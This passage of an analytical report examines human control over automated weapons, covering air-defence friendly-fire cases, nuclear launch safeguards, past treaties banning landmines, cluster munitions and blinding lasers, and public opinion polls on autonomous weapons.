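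Their rescue example also makes the model look safer than it may be. If the vehicle makes the wrong choice about the detour, it loses time and perhaps a life that was already in danger, and the commander can reasonably approve the decision afterwards. An armed drone with the same freedom might have orders to destroy a howitzer and to report if civilians come near, then lose its link just as a van pulls up beside the gun. The commander intended both to destroy the howitzer and to spare civilians, so her intent does not settle whether the drone should attack, and her approval ten minutes later would come too late to control the attack.

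## Human control in air defence and nuclear launch

In air defence, a missile can reach a ship before its officers have time to approve a response, so navies and armies have let some defensive weapons fire by themselves for more than forty years. Nuclear forces automated the detection of an attack but left people to decide how to respond. There were strong military reasons for automating fire in air defence and for keeping humans in control of nuclear launch.

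### From detection to firing

The Phalanx gun has two radars. The first searches for objects flying towards the ship, and the computer works out from their speed and course which of them could hit it. The second follows the most dangerous one. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire when the target comes within range, at up to 75 rounds a second, and the second radar tracks both the target and the bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. When the target breaks up, the system turns to the next. It cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so a sailor has to be sure which they are before switching on automatic mode.

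The curve of the earth limits the time available. A radar h metres above the sea can detect an object k metres above it at a distance of roughly

4.1 × (√h + √k) kilometres.

A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in a minute and a half, and one at twice the speed of sound in about 40 seconds. The Phalanx is effective only over about the last 1.5 kilometres, so it has five seconds to hit the slower missile and two to hit the faster one.

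Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, uses longer-range missiles and so has more time. Its crew can set rules in advance about the speed, height, course and identity of the objects it should attack. At its most automatic setting it fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody intervenes.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, gives its crew a clearer choice. Hawley (2017), an army engineering psychologist who first studied the system in the late 1970s, describes how it works in *Patriot Wars*.

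1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by the way it flies.
2. The system sends out a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen.
3. In semi-automatic mode, nothing happens until an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it.
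4. The missile steers itself to the target, though an operator can still abort it in flight.

The switch at the third step therefore moves the human from in the loop to on the loop. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting friendly traffic. Patriot works lower down, among allied jets and other aircraft that are easy to confuse, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that came in too fast for an operator to manage each step. The army was delighted with the automatic mode and began to rely on it.

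### Why few people objected

Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate air defence systems. Yet no large movement ever formed against the naval Phalanx gun, whose intended targets are missiles rather than people. It fires only at objects coming towards the ship, within a small area of sea that the crew can watch. These features also meet several of Article 36's requirements, since the commander knows what the weapon will attack and where. States have since written exemptions for defensive systems into their policies on autonomy.

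Timing probably matters too, because the Phalanx entered service in 1980 and sailors had relied on it for a generation before Article 36 began its campaign.

What social pressure there was often favoured firing. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles struck the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby, and killed 37 sailors. The navy removed the captain. Fourteen months later the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. This caused worldwide outrage, but it was hard to blame automation, because Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending towards them, and the captain gave the order to fire.

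When missiles are seconds away, c (what the military loses by keeping the human) is enormous, because waiting for a human decision could lose the ship. Even a vigorous campaign would have struggled to outweigh that, so we can infer little from the lack of protest here about what protest could do elsewhere. It is also only partly reassuring that the targets are missiles, because an automatic system fires at whatever its software classifies as a missile, even if the classification is wrong.

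### The Patriot losses of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's, and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado did not answer the identification query, most likely because its transponder had lost power without the crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its operators had little information about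 the wider airspace. The report lists the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew decided to launch and had about a minute to do so. They followed their rules for self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an American army report, puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

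Commanders wanted a second check before any further launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode and that a ready launcher would fire at once. The launched missile flew to where the target should have been, searched with its own radar and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

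The second case is more troubling for anyone who hopes to add a human safeguard to an automatic weapon. The commanders had put a person back between the computer and the launch, but he did not understand that his order would complete the attack. The tracing condition described in the previous section requires that understanding.

The system had also done most of its job. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, and the panel judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same skies. If the chance of wrongly shooting at a friendly aircraft is e per sortie, N is the number of friendly sorties and M the number of enemy missiles engaged, the share of engagements aimed at friends is

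eN ÷ (eN + M).

Patriot batteries mistakenly attacked friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties, or about once in every 20,000. Because they engaged only nine real missiles, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their eleven engagements. Had Iraq fired 500 missiles, the same error rate per sortie would have reduced that share to 0.4 per cent. This calculation is simplified, since not every sortie passed near a Patriot battery, but it shows why a design suited to a massive missile attack was badly suited to this war. The Defense Science Board made the same diagnosis, describing the operating procedure as largely automatic and calling for more operator involvement and control.

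According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody was disciplined. In the F/A-18 case, however, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He had warned about such accidents in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that it had predicted everything.

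### What the army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, responded most quickly. After the second loss, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

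The army also changed its practice. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) describes a briefing that recommended running Patriot manually instead of automatically. According to the briefing, earlier exercises had shown that the system positively identified too few aircraft. The army later added oversight to the chain of command, tested a new battalion-level centre for firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications.

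This looks like military necessity. The Air Force acted during the war, well before the published inquiries, and it had an obvious interest in not losing aircraft to its own side. The British deaths also gave an ally cause for complaint, which may have strengthened the case for reform, but American commanders had ample reason to act without that pressure. They also gave the human a larger role when Iraq was firing few missiles, so c was low. The restriction would have been much harder to keep under heavy bombardment.

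But military necessity can preserve human control only if officers recognise how much they need it. After 1991 the army cut its crews' training and experience because it believed the Patriot system was reliable, and it underestimated the value of human judgment. The friendly-fire deaths of 2003 did not fully correct this error. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley saw simulated friendly-fire incidents much like those of 2003, and in 2017 he reported that the army still had not substantially lengthened training.

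Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee a correct one either. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier group. The ship's friend-or-foe system was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew's reliance on the ship's technology.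 The navy removed the captain and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack. The Associated Press's *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026) reported that the US military blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, not a missile battery, had shot them down. If so, a trained person made the same mistake three times in one engagement. Human judgment has much more military value in air defence when the person has time and an independent way to check the target than when they fear being hit and have only what the machine shows them.

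### A gun on the Korean border

South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun shares most of the features that made air defence acceptable, but its targets are people. Its use is defensive, and it was developed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which is fenced, mined and closed to nearly all civilians. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed it with government funding that began in 2003. Its cameras can detect a person about four kilometres away by day and two by night. The system treats anyone in the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code. If they don't give one, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a machine gun.

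Sources disagree about whether the gun can fire on its own. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode in which the robot itself could fire, and several news organisations repeated this. A Samsung Techwin spokesman denied it in 2010, saying the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not automatically fire at what they detected. Different versions or settings might explain the disagreement, but South Korea keeps the project secret, so outsiders cannot check.

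Even if the company was right that a soldier must approve each shot, that would be weak evidence for social pressure, because waiting for approval puts the army at little disadvantage here. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to cover the two kilometres of night-time range, and even a fast runner needs about eight. A soldier at a screen can use that time to find out whether the figure is an infiltrator or a North Korean trying to defect, which the army also has reason to know. The company's denial is more informative than the gun's design. Makers of ship defences advertise automatic fire, while a company selling a gun to point at people thought it worth insisting that the gun had no such feature. The reputational damage seems to depend more on the target than on the automation.

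### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks the quiet acceptance of air defence has had wider consequences. She and Tom Watts examined automation in 28 air-defence systems, along with well-known failures. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) argues that decades of developing, testing and using these systems have gradually reduced human control in particular decisions to use force. According to an article in E-International Relations, this could spread because norms, or shared standards of appropriate conduct, change when militaries repeatedly do something and others come to regard it as normal. The standard can fall without any government announcing it if crews spend years supervising a machine they cannot effectively correct while officials go on describing the arrangement as human control.

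Patriot's history supports much of this. Hawley writes that the crew's role moved "by degrees" from operating the system to supervising it, and that training did not keep up. American systems of this kind have to remain under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the phrase. Hawley says that in practice officials considered little more than "a warm body" at the control station enough to satisfy the rule. His account is more persuasive than a campaigner's would be because he favours highly automated missile defence where the threat requires it.

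The argument is less secure where it treats all automation in air defence as a loss of human control. Operators have lost some of the real control they had over older anti-aircraft missiles, but they never had such control over ballistic missile interceptions, which no crew could have managed by hand. The events of 2003 are also evidence against a steady decline. After a practice that had become normal killed three airmen, the armed forces tightened human control, though imperfectly.

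Bode's larger claim requires the lower standard of human control to spread from air defence to other weapons. It has begun to spread in legal and philosophical argument, where one could add the Phalanx to Heller's list of accepted torpedoes and mines. But officials often treat defensive systems as an exception, as the British minister did in 2013, and Samsung's denial would have been pointless if decades of automatic ship defence had already made automatic fire at people acceptable. Opponents of the lower standard can also cite precedent. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged Parliament to learn from systems already in use as part of his case for a clearer British definition of autonomous weapons. Practice has lowered what counts as control in air defence, but its effect on other weapons is still a plausible worry more than a demonstrated one.

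### Why nuclear launch kept its people

An air-defence crew that fires at a false target may kill a few people, or a few hundred. A government that launches nuclear missiles at a false warning may start the war it was trying to deter, and it cannot recall the missiles. Nuclear warning is also the most extreme case of the problem that caused Patriot's failures, where real threats are rare and chances for error are many. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so nobody has a record of how the software performs against a real one.

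Waiting is also less of a disadvantage than it appears. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes perhaps ten or fifteen minutes. A country whose own submarines can survive a first strike doesn't have to retaliate before the warheads land. In the notation used earlier, v (the military value of the human decision) is very large and c is modest, so nuclear powers should keep a human in control even if no one outside the armed forces cares.

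Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of that value. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had picked up nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and those above him might have doubted the warning too, so the evidence does not support the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Still, he had a second source of information, a few minutes and enough distrust of the computer to use them, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait did not.

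The strongest military argument for removing people is that an enemy may kill them first. If a surprise strike on Moscow could destroy the leadership, it might prevent any retaliation, which might tempt an enemy to attack. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system that entered service in the mid-1980s and is often called the Dead Hand by Western writers. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the shaking, flashes and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it still had contact with the general staff. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, launch authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country, transmitting firing orders to the surviving missiles.

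According to the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed a Soviet officer involved in the project, the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. This is better evidence for military necessity than anything in air defence. Perimeter was secret, the Soviet press was not free, and no voter or campaigner could have punished the general staff for leaving out the bunker crew. Some social pressure may have come from inside, since officers and party leaders can find such a machine as abhorrent as anyone else does. The leadership also had a selfish reason not to give its most important decision to a computer. But the Soviet Union kept humans in the system under almost none of the outside pressure that mainly concerns this report.

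Unlike Petrov, the bunker officers would have had little to judge by except the sensors' readings and a silent telephone. Their main contribution would have been the ability to refuse. Defenders of Perimeter argue that a leader who knows retaliation is assured can wait out a doubtful warning, so automating one step may protect human judgment at another. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, but how much of it is automatic today is not publicly known.

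In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own version of the Soviet dead hand, using artificial intelligence, because faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond. The Pentagon did not take up the proposal. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month Congress stated as policy in the annual defence act that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system able to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful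 human control.

These commitments probably changed nothing at first, since both governments already had strong reasons to keep a person in charge. The Lima statement has no means of verification and does not define the decision it protects. It could matter later, if missiles become fast enough, or warning software good enough, for a general staff to conclude that the human is a liability. A government that acted on that conclusion would break a public promise to a rival that might then do the same, which adds something to s, the cost of removing the human. Social pressure could make more difference to the minutes before the decision. A president would still comply with the Lima wording if he or she had only ten minutes to choose and relied on a software assessment that no officer like Petrov had had time to question.

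## Earlier bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Bans on particular weapons are a fairer test of public pressure than air defence or nuclear launch, because armies owned or wanted the weapons and outsiders pressed governments to give them up. Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In the earlier notation, the military loss from giving up a weapon replaces c − v, and s is the penalty for breaking the ban.

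### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs. In a fraction of a second, a laser can also destroy the retina of someone looking towards it. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that most governments showed no interest because they thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons would do. At one meeting, experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

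The campaign against landmines created the opportunity to ban blinding lasers. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states agree new rules by consensus, were preparing a conference on landmines, and Sweden insisted on leaving room for lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a ban, and only the United States opposed any ban. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense in July. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, and the conference adopted the ban on 13 October.

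Pressure stopped the rifle laser when the US army was already buying it. The army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the weapon the day before the Pentagon's announcement, and cancelled the programme five weeks later. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, cites plans to buy about 2,500 of the lasers and estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons.

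But giving up blinding lasers was a modest military loss. The weapon needs a clear line of sight, and Human Rights Watch believed that no country had fielded it in significant numbers. A ban that included transfers also suited the United States, because its troops relied heavily on optics. The Marine Corps warned that enemy lasers could permanently blind marines using binoculars or rangefinders, and the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria wanted to convert commercial lasers into weapons.

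The Pentagon also kept the lasers it valued most, because the protocol covers only weapons specifically designed to blind the unaided eye permanently and permits accidental blinding by rangefinders and similar equipment. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections. Within weeks a US Army lawyer wrote that the protocol prohibited only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. The secretary of defense rejected that reading the following May in a letter to a congressman.

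More than 100 states have since joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China. Iran and North Korea have not. There is no good evidence that any army, including those of states that have not joined, has used blinding lasers on a large scale.

### Landmines

The same conference failed to agree on landmines, because the states that used them most could block any decision. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban, with or without the major military powers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada and other small and middle powers worked with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the Nobel Peace Prize before the signing. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite this treaty process outside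 the conference as a model.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids the use of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and gives members four years to destroy their stocks. Mines were more useful than blinding lasers because they are cheap, slow infantry down, and can protect a stretch of front that an army has too few soldiers to hold. They also obstruct the army that lays them, and sometimes kill its own men. How much a state lost by giving them up depended largely on its neighbours. Canada, which destroyed 92,551 mines, did not expect an invasion by land. Finland and Poland, which border Russia, did not join until 2012.

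The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea, and neither did Russia or China. American practice changed anyway. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* credits the treaty with contributing to a "near-global cessation" of mine use. That is too generous, because the armies of Myanmar and Russia kept laying them. The United States did show restraint, but it also had less need for mines, because for most of those years it was invading countries or fighting insurgents, and mines are most useful to an army defending ground against a larger one.

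### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Many of the bomblets fail to explode and then act as landmines. In 1991 the United States, Britain and France dropped 61,000 cluster bombs containing some 20 million bomblets on Iraq and Kuwait, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). After Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon in 2006, Norway organised negotiations outside the CCW, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

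Giving up cluster munitions was a larger sacrifice for Britain than giving up blinding lasers, which it had never fielded. British forces had fired cluster shells around Basra in 2003 and wanted to keep some types, but the prime minister, Gordon Brown, overruled them during the Dublin talks. But Britain was not facing an invasion, and its main ally, the United States, kept its own stocks.

The ban on cluster munitions has more than 110 parties, and none is confirmed to have used them since 2008. The ban has done less to change the behaviour of states outside it. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine since 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. When Ukraine ran short of ordinary artillery shells in 2023, the United States began sending it cluster shells, and Human Rights Watch's *cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) counts at least seven announced transfers by October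 2024. Thailand used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran fired them at Israel in 2026. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but it has since agreed a three-year contract with the United States.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster-munition treaty on 6 March 2025, after its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024. Officials cited Russia's use of the weapon and said Lithuania needed every available means of defence, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Withdraws from Cluster Munitions Ban, Citing Security Concerns*. Membership had required little of Lithuania until then. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Lithuania* (2025) lists no stockpile, no contaminated land and no victims. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal.

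Twelve days later the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, who said the enemy was "not bound by any conventions". Finland followed, citing its deteriorating security. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates when the five countries filed their withdrawals, each of which took effect six months later.

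| State | Filed | Took effect | Plans for anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None when it announced its intention to leave |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
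| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers |

Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland expects to pay €100 million for mines, or about €100 each. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) contrasts the purchase with the country's support for international control of artificial intelligence.

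Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend" the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia had gained an "asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of mines. In December, the other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since made and used mines, including some dropped by drones, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

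The United States also loosened its restrictions on anti-personnel mines. In late 2024 the Biden administration sent them to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to its policy. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy, removing its geographic limits and letting regional commanders decide when to use mines that deactivate themselves. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes campaigners' evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran in March 2026.

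Five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, and all of them border Russia. The treaty still has 162 parties, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

### Calculation or taboo

One theory of why weapons bans last is that governments give up weapons they can do without, respect a ban as long as breaking it would do them more harm than good, and leave when the threat they face grows. This explains well which countries left the landmine treaty and when. At least 22 parties, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, and 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of the five governments changed its mind. On this theory, the risk of a Russian invasion outweighed any damage the critics could do to the governments' reputations.

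The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argue that calculation is only part of the explanation. In their view, governments can come to regard a weapon as something a civilised state does not use, and officials then rule it out before weighing its advantages. Tannenwald studied American decisions about nuclear weapons, including the decisions not to use them in Korea and Vietnam, where opponents on the battlefield had none. She finds that moral revulsion and fear of world opinion both influenced officials. Sceptics answer that there were few suitable targets and that the Soviet Union might have responded.

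Price, who had written a history of the taboo on chemical weapons, made a similar argument about landmines. Campaigners linked mines to a much older rule against indiscriminate killing and made governments explain why they still needed a weapon that armies had long treated as ordinary. This helps to explain why the United States followed much of a treaty it had refused to sign. It may also explain why Ukraine offered a legal argument for laying mines when it could have laid them without one, and why ministers of the countries leaving the treaty promised to go on protecting civilians. But such promises are easy to make, and governments that considered mines truly unacceptable would be unlikely to plan to make 15 million of them or talk openly about exporting them.

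None of the states that left the landmine treaty has proposed leaving the ban on chemical weapons, even though the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops. The taboo theory predicts this, since revulsion against gas is older and stronger than revulsion against mines. But military calculation could also explain it, because gas does little against soldiers with masks, whereas mines would slow a Russian advance.

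Which theory is right affects how long a ban is likely to last. A taboo makes officers and ministers unwilling to use the weapon even after allies and voters have lost interest, though it takes decades to form and can still fail. The evidence so far suggests that the landmine ban created a taboo strong enough to restrain a superpower fighting weaker opponents, but not small states that feared invasion.

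### How far the comparison with autonomy holds

Mines are easy to campaign against because they stay in the ground after a war, and investigators can photograph them, trace their makers and count the people they injure. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84 per cent of them civilians. Deaths caused by autonomous drones are harder to document. The wounds are the same as those from a piloted drone, and the wreckage may be identical because the difference can lie in a software setting.

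This affects s directly. Let p be the chance that outsiders discover that a force has removed the human, and L the penalty if they do. Then, roughly,

s = p × L.

In the invented example of the jammed drones, v was 30 and c was 45, and an ally's threat to withhold intelligence, worth 25 units, kept the operators in place. That assumed the ally would certainly find out if the army removed them. If the ally had only an even chance of finding out, s would be 12.5 and v + s would be 42.5, so the army would remove the operators. The threat works only if p, the chance of discovery, is above 60 per cent. This chance is close to one for mines that stay in the ground for years, but it could be very low for a software mode unless inspectors can examine code and flight records or somebody inside the force discloses its use.

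Autonomy is closer to the blinding laser, which uses much the same technology as a lawful rangefinder. The negotiators therefore banned only lasers designed to blind, which left difficult cases. As Doswald-Beck points out, a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars, so nobody can honestly call the blindness incidental. A ban on weapons "specifically designed" to attack without human approval would invite the same evasion, since a maker could describe the autonomous mode as a backup for when the radio link fails. The laser negotiators could at least define a distinctive injury, which they did using a standard eye-test score.

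The landmine treaty is a useful precedent because it distinguishes between two ways of setting off the same device. Members may use a Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if a soldier watches and fires it, but not if a tripwire lets the victim set it off. Governments therefore agreed that the absence of a human decision can make an otherwise permitted weapon unacceptable. However, they objected mainly to the civilians landmines killed, and the cluster-munition treaty treats some automation as an improvement. It exempts certain munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each bomblet can detect and attack a single target by itself. The drafters expected such weapons to leave fewer duds and hit fewer bystanders. A campaign against autonomous weapons therefore has to persuade governments that the absence of a human decision matters even when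 the weapon is accurate.

Autonomy would also be harder than landmines to give up permanently. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed their stocks and closed production lines, which made their decision slow to reverse. Finland filed its withdrawal in July 2025 and does not expect to start producing mines until 2028. An army that promised to keep a human in the loop could keep the autonomous software, test it in simulation and install it across a fleet of drones in the first days of a war.

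## Surveys and experiments on what the public and soldiers accept

Most people tell pollsters that they oppose autonomous weapons. That opposition protects human control only if it lasts through a war in which such weapons could save the country's own troops, and only if people care enough to punish a government that ignores them. Researchers have tested the first condition fairly well, mainly on Americans, but there is much less evidence on the second.

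### What the polls found

The most widely quoted figures come from three polls that the market research company Ipsos ran between 2017 and 2021, the last two for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Each time, Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that, unlike the drones of the day, could choose and attack targets "without human intervention", and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61 per cent of 18,795 adults were opposed in late 2018, 22 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure. Opposition had been 56 per cent in January 2017. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that it was 61 per cent again in the third poll, of 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey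 Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives the third poll's figure as 62 per cent, or 75 per cent when the 17 per cent who were unsure are excluded.

Opposition in the 2018 poll was highest in Turkey (78 per cent), South Korea and Hungary (both 74 per cent). Americans opposed the weapons by 52 per cent to 24, Israelis split evenly, and half of Indian respondents were in favour. The online panels in India, China, Russia and several other countries reached mainly richer and better-connected people, so those results are not representative of whole populations. In the third poll, older people were more opposed than younger ones, and men were more likely than women to be in favour.

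Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. In both later polls, 66 per cent of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Slightly more than half said the weapons would be unaccountable, and more than 40 per cent worried about technical failures. With 61 per cent of respondents opposed, roughly two in five of all respondents objected on the moral ground that machines should not be allowed to kill. Another fifth were opposed only for other reasons, some of which better engineering or clearer rules might remove.

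More recent American polls find larger majorities for human control. On 25 February 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon was then threatening the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the company's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of respondents, and 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

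The wording of the question makes a large difference. Morning Consult questioned another 2,200 adults in early March for Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and 73 per cent supported requiring an operator's approval before an AI-powered system could kill. But when the same people were asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57 per cent said no and 29 per cent said yes. The two questions are close to opposites, so about as many people should have said no to the second as supported the first. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests, which would inflate support for human control in the first question and for autonomy in the second.

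ITIF's respondents also distinguished between researching autonomous weapons and deploying them. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy them, while 49 per cent would research them without deploying them and 13 per cent opposed even research. In a separate question, 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. A country that did this would have the software ready when a war began, and its restraint would then depend on whether the public still objected to deployment.

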